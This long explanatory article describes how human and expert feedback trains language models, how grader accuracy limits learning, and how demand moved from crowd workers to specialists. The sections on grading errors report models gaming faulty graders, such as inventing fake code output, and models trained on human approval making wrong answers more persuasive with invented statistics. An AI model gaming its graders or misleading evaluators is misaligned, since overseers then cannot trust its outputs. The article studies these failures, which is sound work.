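# Why frontier language models need PhD-level experts for training feedback, and where the supply runs out

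## How human feedback enters the training of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until its predictions are good. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. Given a patient's blood results, it may continue with a diagnosis or with another patient's blood results, since both occur in the text it learned from. The next stage, called post-training, shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of it relies on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of what a good answer is. Developers once got most of this feedback from people with no special training. They now also hire doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates, and the reasons begin with what each kind of feedback requires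 of the person giving it.

People give feedback in three ways. They write answers for the model to imitate, choose between answers that models have written, or write tasks with a scheme that a machine can use to grade the attempts. A typical post-training run uses all three.

A single medical question can illustrate all of these kinds of feedback. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a sample from a training set of about 20,000. (The researchers work at Scale AI, a data vendor, meaning a company that recruits and manages people to produce training data for AI developers.) The patient is a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a pH of 7.05 where about 7.4 is normal. His base deficit, a measure of how much alkali the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should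 get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies the deficit by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends giving only about 150 mEq because correcting the whole deficit quickly can do harm.

### Writing answers to imitate

In the simplest case, called supervised fine-tuning, a person writes a full answer to a question. Training then adjusts the model so that each successive word of that answer becomes more likely after the question. The method is the same as in the first stage, but it uses a few thousand chosen examples instead of an enormous body of text.

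The writer has to know the formula, the danger of applying it in full, a sensible first dose, and how to explain all this to a colleague. The writer also has to notice errors in the question. A base deficit of 40 looks too high for this patient. The usual formula, applied to his other blood values, gives a figure closer to 25, which reduces the full correction from 780 mEq to about 490. A doctor writing the answer should question the figure of 40. The reference answer, which came from an existing dataset and may not have been written by a physician, uses it without comment, and a model trained on that answer would learn to do the same.

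Imitation also seems to make rather poor use of what the writer knows. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 20.4% when trained to imitate the experts' answers and 34.8% when trained against the human-written marking criteria, using the method described below. Part of that gap is to be expected, since the test marks answers by the same sort of criteria.

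*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from fine-tuning another small model on 9,000 written answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 questions outside the training set showed no lasting improvement. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the answers using the physicians' criteria and ideal replies, so the trial is better evidence about imitation as a method than about physicians' own writing.

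### Comparing answers

In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Suppose a model gives two replies to the bicarbonate question. Both apply the same formula, but one recommends that the doctor give all 780 mEq within four hours, while the other recommends 150 mEq. A person who judges which reply is better is making a preference comparison.

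Developers collect such comparisons in large numbers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the two scores, and *P* is the probability that a person picks A, which depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, *P* is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, *P* is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without human input, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly.

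The person choosing no longer has to work out the dose, but does have to know that the patient should not get the whole calculated amount at once, because the two replies differ only on that point. A generalist annotator, who is paid to write or judge model answers without special training in the subject, can check the multiplication, find it correct in both, and reasonably prefer the reply that makes up the whole shortfall. The reward model then learns to score the dangerous dose higher.

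Doctors and lay people often prefer different answers to medical questions. Lyu and colleagues had three physicians judge each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical queries. Ordinary users had already judged most of the pairs, and the physicians' choices matched theirs only 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

### Writing tasks and marking schemes

Both methods so far need a person for every example, but reinforcement learning (RL) can work with less human input. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader scores each rollout, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The grader can be a reward model, which is how preference comparisons affect the language model's training, or a person can specify in advance what counts as success. An RL task, in this sense, is a prompt together with a grader that decides how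 far an attempt meets the goal.

Grading is cleanest when a program can compute the score, for instance by running code against its tests or by checking a proof. Such a score is called a verifiable reward, and nobody has to read the attempt. The bicarbonate question is hard to grade this way. A program could look for the number 150 in the last line, but it would then fail a careful reply that recommended 130 and pass a reply that reached 150 by luck. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that a medical answer may be partly correct, or incomplete, or sound apart from one unsafe claim.

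The substitute is a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that another model uses to mark an answer. The rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print for this question has seven items. Two are essential: the reply must apply the formula correctly, and it must recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The others include explaining why the correction is partial and using the patient's own figures. In one version of their method, the score is the total weight of the items a reply satisfies divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. On a strict reading, a reply that works the formula and uses the patient's figures properly but then orders all 780 mEq scores 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. A reply that satisfies every item scores 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable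 reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

Whoever writes the rubric has to know the answer, foresee how a reply could go wrong, decide which errors matter most, and word each item so that a model can mark it without medical judgement of its own. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote this one from the reference answer and copied its doubtful base deficit. One item requires the working to arrive at 780 mEq, so a reply that challenged the figure of 40 and recalculated would lose marks.

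Many tasks require actions as well as words. The model attempts these in an RL environment, a simulated setting for RL tasks. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI labs and environment-building startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give a copy of Excel as an example. The task might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

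In a hospital version of the bicarbonate case, the model would open the patient's record, find the blood results, order the infusion and write the note. PhysicianBench, which is a test and not a training set, has similar tasks. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 100 cases from 21 specialties and 670 checkpoints. Programs check the state of the health record, and rubrics cover the reasoning and the documentation. The writer of such a case has to know both what the order should be and how a hospital handles it.

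### Why attempts must score differently

Even with a sound grader, the model learns from a task only if its attempts get different scores. Zhu and colleagues use a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, in which the model answers the same question eight times. The algorithm subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If three attempts pass with a score of 1 and five fail with 0, each pass gets about +1.21 and each failure about −0.72. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

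The chance that every attempt at a task gets the same result depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. At a pass rate of 50%, eight independent attempts all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. At a pass rate of 2%, all eight fail about 85% of the time, and the computing used for them is wasted. With 64 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to about 27%. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from the people they questioned, several of whom wanted a task to have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

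Rubrics reduce the problem, because two wrong replies can be wrong to different degrees, but they do not remove it. In the training run of Zhu and colleagues, all eight replies got identical scores on 2.80% of questions in the first pass through the data and on 7.73% in the third. By then 85.2% of those ties were at the maximum score, because the questions had become too easy for the model. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and the replacements have to be harder. In medicine, this requires someone who knows enough to write and mark a harder case.

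### Facts, taste and knowledge of the job

The feedback people give in any of these methods mixes facts, matters of taste, and knowledge of how a job is done. It is a fact, for example, that rapid overcorrection can harm the patient. Whether the reply should open with the dose or the reasoning is a matter of taste. Knowledge of the job includes how a particular ward orders the infusion and who repeats the blood test afterwards. It helps to keep these apart because a developer can run out of one kind while having plenty of another.

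One person who knows the right answer to a factual question can settle it for everyone, and a grader can reuse that answer indefinitely. But feedback about correctness only helps when the person knows something the model gets wrong, and fewer people do each time the model improves.

A rater's expertise does not limit feedback about taste in the same way. Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, and a person cannot be less expert than the model about which tone that person likes in a reply. But raters often disagree. Lyu and colleagues assigned three physicians to each pair, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of pairs. Preferences also change over time and with the framing of the question, as Lambert notes, so more comparisons may only give a more precise average of the preferences of whoever happened to be choosing.

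Taste also influences experts' choices in comparisons that are supposed to be about facts. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed about 5,200 comparisons in which clinicians both picked a winner and rated each answer. In 39.0% of the comparisons, the winner had scored no higher for accuracy than the loser, by the same clinician's rating. It had scored lower in only 2.1%, so most of these were ties on accuracy, decided by something else. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, though this somewhat overstates the role of style because completeness matters in medicine. In *MedArena* (2026), another collection of clinicians' choices, bold type was associated with winning. A reward model trained on such choices combines all these influences into a single score, which doesn't show how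 much of it reflects medical quality.

Knowledge of the job is scarce because few people have written it down. It also varies between employers and goes out of date when the software changes. Barber and Denain found demand growing quickly for tasks that require it, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. One founder told them that people who create tasks need subject knowledge and skill at prompting models more than machine-learning skill. A doctorate doesn't guarantee this job knowledge. Barber and Denain expect the company that makes a program like Salesforce or Slack to know its quirks better than anyone else.

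## Why feedback fails when the grader cannot tell right from wrong

A grader's knowledge of blood chemistry or expense reports affects training only through the grades they give. If right and wrong answers get the same grades, the model has nothing to learn from them. A grader's true positive rate is the share of correct answers they accept, and their false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is the Youden index, or *J*, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and a grader who tosses a coin or accepts everything has a *J* of 0. A grader with a negative *J* accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

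### The learning threshold

In January 2026 Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a formula for what *J* does to reinforcement learning. They analysed group relative policy optimization, the algorithm introduced earlier, in the simplest case: every answer is right or wrong, and every grade is a pass or a fail. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, it changes during training at the rate

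$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the grades. For pass-or-fail grades, *σ* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of all answers the grader accepts.

The ratio *J*/*σ* arises because the algorithm rescales grades around their average, *q*. After rescaling, right answers have an average grade of (true positive rate − *q*)/*σ*, and wrong answers have an average of (false positive rate − *q*)/*σ*. The gap between these averages is *J*/*σ*, and only this gap moves the model toward right answers. The factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² is largest when half the answers are wrong and falls to zero when the model is always right or always wrong, so even a perfect grader cannot help with a question the model never gets right.

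Because everything else in the formula is positive, wrong answers become rarer when *J* is positive and take over when it is negative. When *J* is zero, the model drifts. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python while corrupting the test results by set amounts. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

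As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a model's answers are wrong. An expert and a non-expert both accept 90% of the right answers, but the expert accepts 30% of the wrong ones and the non-expert accepts 85%. Another grader prefers fluent prose. The wrong answers in this subject happen to be more fluent, so that grader accepts 85% of them and 80% of the right ones.

| Grader | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | *J* | *q* | *σ* | *J*/*σ* |
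|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Expert | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Non-expert | 90% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Prefers fluent answers | 80% | 85% | −0.05 | 0.825 | 0.38 | −0.13 |

The expert's signal is about eight times as strong as the non-expert's. As wrong answers become rarer, the ratio rises toward twelve, because the two values of *σ* converge and only the difference in *J* remains. The grader who prefers fluent answers makes the model worse almost as fast as the non-expert makes it better. It would be hard to tell these two graders apart with a simple accuracy check, since one grades 52.5% of answers correctly and the other 47.5%.

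The non-expert's disadvantage is larger than the factor of eight suggests. The formula describes the average push, but each training step uses only a handful of attempts, and Rad and colleagues note that the actual path fluctuates around the average. By the usual two-standard-error rule, it would take about 350 right and 350 wrong answers graded by the non-expert to be reasonably sure that right answers get higher grades on average, compared with about four of each graded by the expert.

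In theory, though, training can still succeed with a poor grader. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of grader noise as "rate, not fate": if *J* is positive, training with a noisy grader reaches the same result as training with a perfect one but takes longer, roughly twice as many steps for a *J* of 0.5. By that reasoning, a developer could hire the non-experts and train for eight to twelve times as long. This assumes that *J* stays constant and that the grader's errors are random.

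### Why *J* falls as the model improves

Suppose the model's wrong replies to the bicarbonate question are of two kinds. Some contain an arithmetic error, while others get the arithmetic right but order the whole 780 mEq at once, which is an overdose. A generalist annotator accepts 90% of right replies and 10% of those with an arithmetic error. The annotator also accepts 90% of the overdoses, because they look right to anyone who doesn't know the danger. For this grader, *J* is 0.8 times the share of wrong replies that contain arithmetic errors.

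Early in training, slips might make up 80% of the errors. The generalist's *J* is then 0.64, slightly better than the expert's in the table. But training removes the slips because they get low grades. When slips are down to 10% of the remaining errors, *J* is 0.08, and when they are gone it is zero. The generalist is as careful as before, but the model's only remaining mistakes are overdoses, which the generalist cannot see.

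Measurements on automatic graders fit this account. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. In one of them, language models checked answers without an answer key. As the models producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17%. *J* cannot exceed that share, so its maximum fell by the same amount. Checking also rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest.

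That study compared fixed sets of answers and involved no training. The same review includes a training experiment, which is closer to real conditions. A weak model marked medical answers against rubrics, and as training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger marker showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi still treat declining accuracy as a hypothesis for graders that have an answer key, because hardly anyone has measured it during training.

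There is less evidence on people. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experienced professionals compared pieces of work and agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. A falling *J* would produce this pattern, but graders also disagree when two pieces of work are equally good, so the pattern isn't proof.

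### Random and systematic error

Rad and colleagues built their theory for automatic verifiers, so applying it to people is an inference. People's judgements usually reach the model through a reward model or a rubric, which can improve *J* or leave it as bad as it was. Ordinary users often disagreed with physicians about medical answers in the comparison described earlier. If those disagreements are random mistakes, a reward model trained on thousands of such choices can learn the majority pattern and become much more reliable than any one user. But if they come from a shared misconception, the reward model learns the misconception and applies it to every attempt.

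*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines random and systematic grading errors. A random error is equally likely on every correct answer, and equally likely on every wrong one. A systematic error depends on something about the question or the answer, such as the format, a particular word, or how close the answer comes to the truth. A model can learn to produce whatever triggers systematic errors, which it cannot do for random errors.

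Random grading errors do little harm until they become frequent. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems. They deliberately inverted the grade of every attempt at a set fraction of the problems, redrawn each time a problem came up. The model's average score was 89.0% with clean grades. It stayed within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%, fell about 2 points at 30% and dropped sharply from 40%. Because right and wrong answers were equally likely to be misgraded, an error rate of 20% means a *J* of 0.6, the same as the expert's in the table, and 30% means 0.4. The test had only 90 problems, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

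Inverting a whole group of grades is a mild form of corruption, though, because the training update still points in exactly the right direction on average and is only weaker. Plesner and colleagues also flipped the grades of 10% of individual attempts, and in another variant 10% of individual test results. Final scores fell by 2 to 3 points, at least as much as when they inverted 30% of whole groups, though each variant had only two runs. Inverted grades can do more damage to other models. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 72.0% with the grades for 40% of questions inverted, against 75.9% with clean grades. A Llama model of similar size, from Meta, collapsed at 30%, where *J* was still 0.4.

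Qwen models have also improved when *J* was zero, which the formula rules out. One gained 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test when trained with random grades, compared with 29.1 points with true grades. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, and one possibility is that the test problems were in the data used for the Qwen model's first stage of training. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 training studies, 44 of which used a Qwen model, so some of the reported tolerance for grading errors may be specific to Qwen models.

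The larger problem is that people who lack the relevant knowledge make systematic errors. Anyone who doesn't know why rapid correction is dangerous will approve the 780 mEq dose every time.

Egashira and colleagues tested this kind of repeatable error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they knew the true answer and could build faults into the grader. Moderate random error only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the model switched to another format. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every attempt passed by about training step 50, and learning stalled. Of their tests, this is probably the most similar to grading by a non-expert who knows roughly what an answer should look like.

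In other runs the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model began writing imitation computer code and making up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the false positive rate is very low at the start. An error rate measured in advance isn't enough to predict the outcome, which depends on whether the model can find the fault and how much damage exploiting it does.

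A positive *J* therefore doesn't guarantee that training will improve the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in one comparison of model judges, those with 81% accuracy or less left the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy gives a *J* of 0.62, which should be more than enough according to the formula.

These faults were either planted or belonged to model judges. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) examined the flaws that ordinary tests already have. Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 Python tasks. One was graded by the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which passed certain wrong programs every time. The other was graded by about a hundred tests per task. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, and the statistics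 made a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, the share of false positives was 43.8 points higher than on clean tasks. The average hides this gap and makes the weak tests look good enough. Of the 2,821 false positives that earned a reward, 47.57% were programs with real bugs. The lasting harm was small at this scale, because the false positives didn't multiply during training and the model had been making the same errors before training began. A check on the average quality of human grades could miss a similar problem, because a grader may be sound on most topics but reward errors on a few, and only someone who knows those topics would notice.

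### What human graders miss

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and other capable people comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that domain experts wrote to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions whose flaws they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

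Those scores are for answering questions, but they allow a rough estimate of *J*. Suppose a grader works out an answer and accepts the model's answer if it matches, and that the grader's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. If the grader is right with probability *a*, then *J* is (4*a* − 1)/3. That gives 0.53 for the experts, or 0.65 using their higher score, and 0.12 for the non-experts. Even 0.12 may be too high, because a tempting wrong option tends to attract both the grader and the model. If slightly more than half of a non-expert's mistakes fall on the wrong option the model chose, *J* drops below zero.

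An answer key with random errors would do better than a grader who cannot tell right from wrong. Plesner and colleagues trained a model on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on the other 198. The model scored 60.3% when they inverted the grades for a random 30% of questions (*J* = 0.4) and 60.0% when they inverted none, with a single run of each.

GPQA overstates the gap between experts and non-experts on everyday work, because its question writers set out to stump non-experts. The test is also out of date. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, already higher than the skilled non-experts, and current models have outscored the experts too.

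*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against human approval makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. It used two tasks and models that are now old. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 computing students had ten minutes to check it and could run it on their own inputs.

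Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. On the reading task, this false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, the models backed wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

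In the worst case, evaluators went from misjudging 42.9% of answers to misjudging 58.5%. If about half of the answers were right, their *J* fell from about +0.14 to about −0.17, low enough that more of their feedback would make a model worse. They weren't being lazy, since they used the full three minutes both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, raises a serious objection to this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage at all. When they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose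 from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer raised its reward at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without the human evaluators.

So the experiment is poor evidence that normal training teaches models to mislead people. It works better as an accidental test of the threshold. A reward model without access to the passage cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so its *J* must have been close to zero, and it could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. Accuracy stayed near 50% while the arguments became more persuasive. The comparison is imperfect because the model being trained usually lacked the information too. But the human measurements are still valid, and they show that people given a few minutes to judge accept many more wrong answers once a model has learned to sound right.

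### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

Fluent text can mislead lay graders even when nobody has trained a model to persuade them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 300 non-experts in total, using AI answers that four physicians had sorted by accuracy. Participants rated the inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. They also found the inaccurate answers (4.56 out of 5) about as easy to understand as the accurate ones (4.53), and easier than the doctors' (4.32). Clarity did not indicate accuracy, though this too was an early model. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise concludes that fluent language and citations strongly shape people's judgements and can hide factual errors.

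In the most direct recent comparison, which concerns fiction, trained readers and general readers had opposite preferences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 10,920 blind choices between short literary passages by AI models and by writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The judges were 28 readers with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human prose, choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13). The general readers preferred the AI text, choosing it about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82). A reward model built on the trained readers' choices would therefore push a model's writing in the opposite direction from one built on the general readers'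 choices.

The trained readers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.41 on writing quality, against 0.08 for the general readers. But experts can agree because they share tastes as well as knowledge, and the trained readers here came from the same group that wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each imitated author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI text too.

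Calculating *J* also requires correct answers to compare against, and experts don't always supply them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgements of how well people had expressed empathy. The experts mostly agreed, but they disagreed often enough that the researchers did not treat their labels as the correct answers. Instead, the researchers compared how closely the experts agreed with each other to how closely models and crowd workers agreed with the experts.

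A claim to expertise doesn't establish someone's *J* either. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell how many individuals the word "they" referred to in a text. Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English language scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment site's wording didn't make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics.

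Even on work that needs no special training, individual workers can vary widely in reliability. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of comments that 4,048 crowd workers had marked as personal attacks or not. The workers' agreement with the reference label ranged from 9% to 100%, and 9% is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. A model trained on everyone's labels equally learns the bad ones too. The researchers instead had the model estimate each worker's reliability as it trained and give less weight to labels that looked like guesses. On three datasets limited to the most and least reliable workers, this improved accuracy by an average of 2.9 points over the best alternative.

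A method like this needs some reliable workers. It has no outside source of truth, so if everyone accepts an answer that recommends an overdose, their agreement looks like reliability. There may also be few workers worth weighting heavily compared with a good automatic grader. Existing reward models and automatic metrics often outperform non-expert raters, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), and in those cases only the highest-quality human labels can improve them further.

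## How the work moved from crowd workers to experts, and what experts now produce

The first large labelling workforces rarely had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the questions were easy. For example, workers recorded whether a picture showed a car or a carrot (Reuters, *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers*, September 2024). Most of them lived in Africa or Asia, and some earned as little as $2 an hour. Almost any adult has a *J* close to 1 on such questions, so developers had no reason to pay for more knowledgeable workers. Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the data vendor Invisible Technologies, calls this kind of work "commodity labeling" in Fast Company's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* (late 2025).

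From about 2020, contractors helped train language models by writing sample answers and choosing between pairs of model answers, according to Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* (2026). He credits this crowdsourced work with progress from GPT-3 towards ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of it still paid what image labelling had paid. Goldman (2024) writes in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* that OpenAI made ChatGPT less toxic using labelling outsourced to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour.

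Factual errors were harder for crowd workers to handle. In spring 2022, OpenAI approached Invisible, a company that had until then automated office work, such as digitising menus for a food delivery company. Invisible's founder, Francis Pedraza, told Reuters that an early version of ChatGPT made things up and that OpenAI wanted human feedback to correct it. A contractor needs to know some Swedish history, or have time to look it up, to catch an invented fact about it, so Invisible began to hire by subject. By September 2024 it had 5,000 people with doctorates, master's degrees or specialist work experience, and more than 1,000 contract workers were serving OpenAI alone.

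Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, which builds models for businesses, told Reuters that a year earlier the company "could get away with hiring undergraduates" to improve its models in a general way. By the time of the interview, licensed physicians were teaching the models how to behave in medical settings, and financial analysts and accountants were doing the same for their own fields. Matt Shumer, who ran the AI-assistant startup Otherside AI, told Goldman that over a couple of years the data his company needed for fine-tuning had gone from middle-school level to high school, then college, then expert.

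At first the experts did much the same work as the crowd workers they replaced. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works for Mercor, told Fast Company that she gives models puzzling cases from her practice, looks for where they fail, and writes the response she would have wanted, perhaps ranking one possible diagnosis higher.

Increasingly, though, developers want experts to create ways to grade a model's answers. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Foody distinguishes between data that shows a model good work and data that measures success, such as a rubric or a test for a piece of code. He considers the second kind more valuable because a model can attempt the problem many times and learn from every score. For Mercor's first big project, experts wrote rubrics for "deep research" agents, which search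 the web before they answer. In 2025 the experts also began to create documents and messages for simulated workplaces.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made its change in one evening. On 12 September 2025 it emailed at least 500 people on the team that trained its chatbot, Grok, to tell them that it was cutting back its generalist "AI tutors" and that they had lost their jobs. Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* relayed the news from Business Insider, which had seen the messages. Asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post in which it promised to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger. The cut interrupted rapid growth, since the team had gained about 700 people since February, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). The new specialists were still going to do a good deal of labelling. The job description in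 Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* asks for "inputs, labels and annotations", along with audio recordings and video sessions.

### Why developers wanted experts

Developers may have turned to experts because models became too good for non-experts to correct, or because developers began to aim at professional work, which non-experts could not have judged however weak the model was. If the first reason holds, the pool of people who can help in each subject will keep shrinking as models improve, whereas the second would spread demand to occupations that nobody had recruited from before, as long as developers keep choosing new kinds of work.

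Most of the testimony fits both explanations. Cohere changed its trainers' level of education and their subject at the same time, so Zhang's remark can't show which explanation is right. Shumer's account sounds more like outgrowing, although an AI assistant may also have taken on more ambitious jobs over those two years. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that "anything high stakes" needs expert labels, a reason unrelated to the model's ability. He said that legal advice is high stakes, while a chat with a virtual friend is not.

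Many of the people who describe the shift also profit from it. Handshake, a career network for students, now sells the labour of its members with advanced degrees. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside the expert network training every frontier AI model* presents the move from generalists to experts as a once-in-a-lifetime business opportunity. Zhang, Shumer and xAI are better sources because they were paying for the experts.

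Programming helps separate the explanations because developers have targeted it all along. It was among the first subjects for reinforcement learning, so a new target cannot easily explain why the required skill keeps rising. Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, told Fast Company that software engineers now need experience in a niche programming language or extremely strong scores in competitive coding. For some projects, so few people are good enough that Mercor looks for them by name. Barber and Denain heard that coding tasks also increasingly imitate a whole job, with project-tracking software as well as code. But that change wouldn't explain the demand for high contest scores, which seems to come from models outgrowing less skilled programmers.

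Changes in what labs train models to do explain other hiring better than rising difficulty does. Mercor's job listings in late 2025 included "recreation workers" and a bilingual marketing expert, and it seems unlikely that models already knew more about recreation than everyone else. Foody complained in October 2025 that AI research had concentrated on academic tests such as GPQA and olympiad mathematics, which he called "wholly disconnected" from what customers want. Mercor's alternative, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), tests models on the work of investment bankers, consultants, lawyers and primary care doctors, with tasks that take an expert 3.5 hours on average. While demand for office tasks was growing, one person told Barber and Denain that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. That would be surprising if difficulty alone drove demand, although mathematics tasks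 are also easy to produce and a program can often check the answers.

The bar therefore seems to have risen within programming, and probably the sciences, because models outgrew the earlier workers. Bankers, lawyers and customer-service staff seem to have been brought in because developers began targeting new kinds of work. The term "PhD-level" describes only some of these people, since in professional work developers are often paying for years of practice.

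Edwin Chen, chief executive of the data vendor Surge AI, told Fast Company that specialists make up a growing share of trainers, but that people with more general knowledge still contribute because models need steady training even on basic problems. xAI paused its hiring of specialists in June 2026, after a recruitment push that included accountants, scientists and comedians, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team still included hundreds of experts a few days later.

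### Writing a task and solving it

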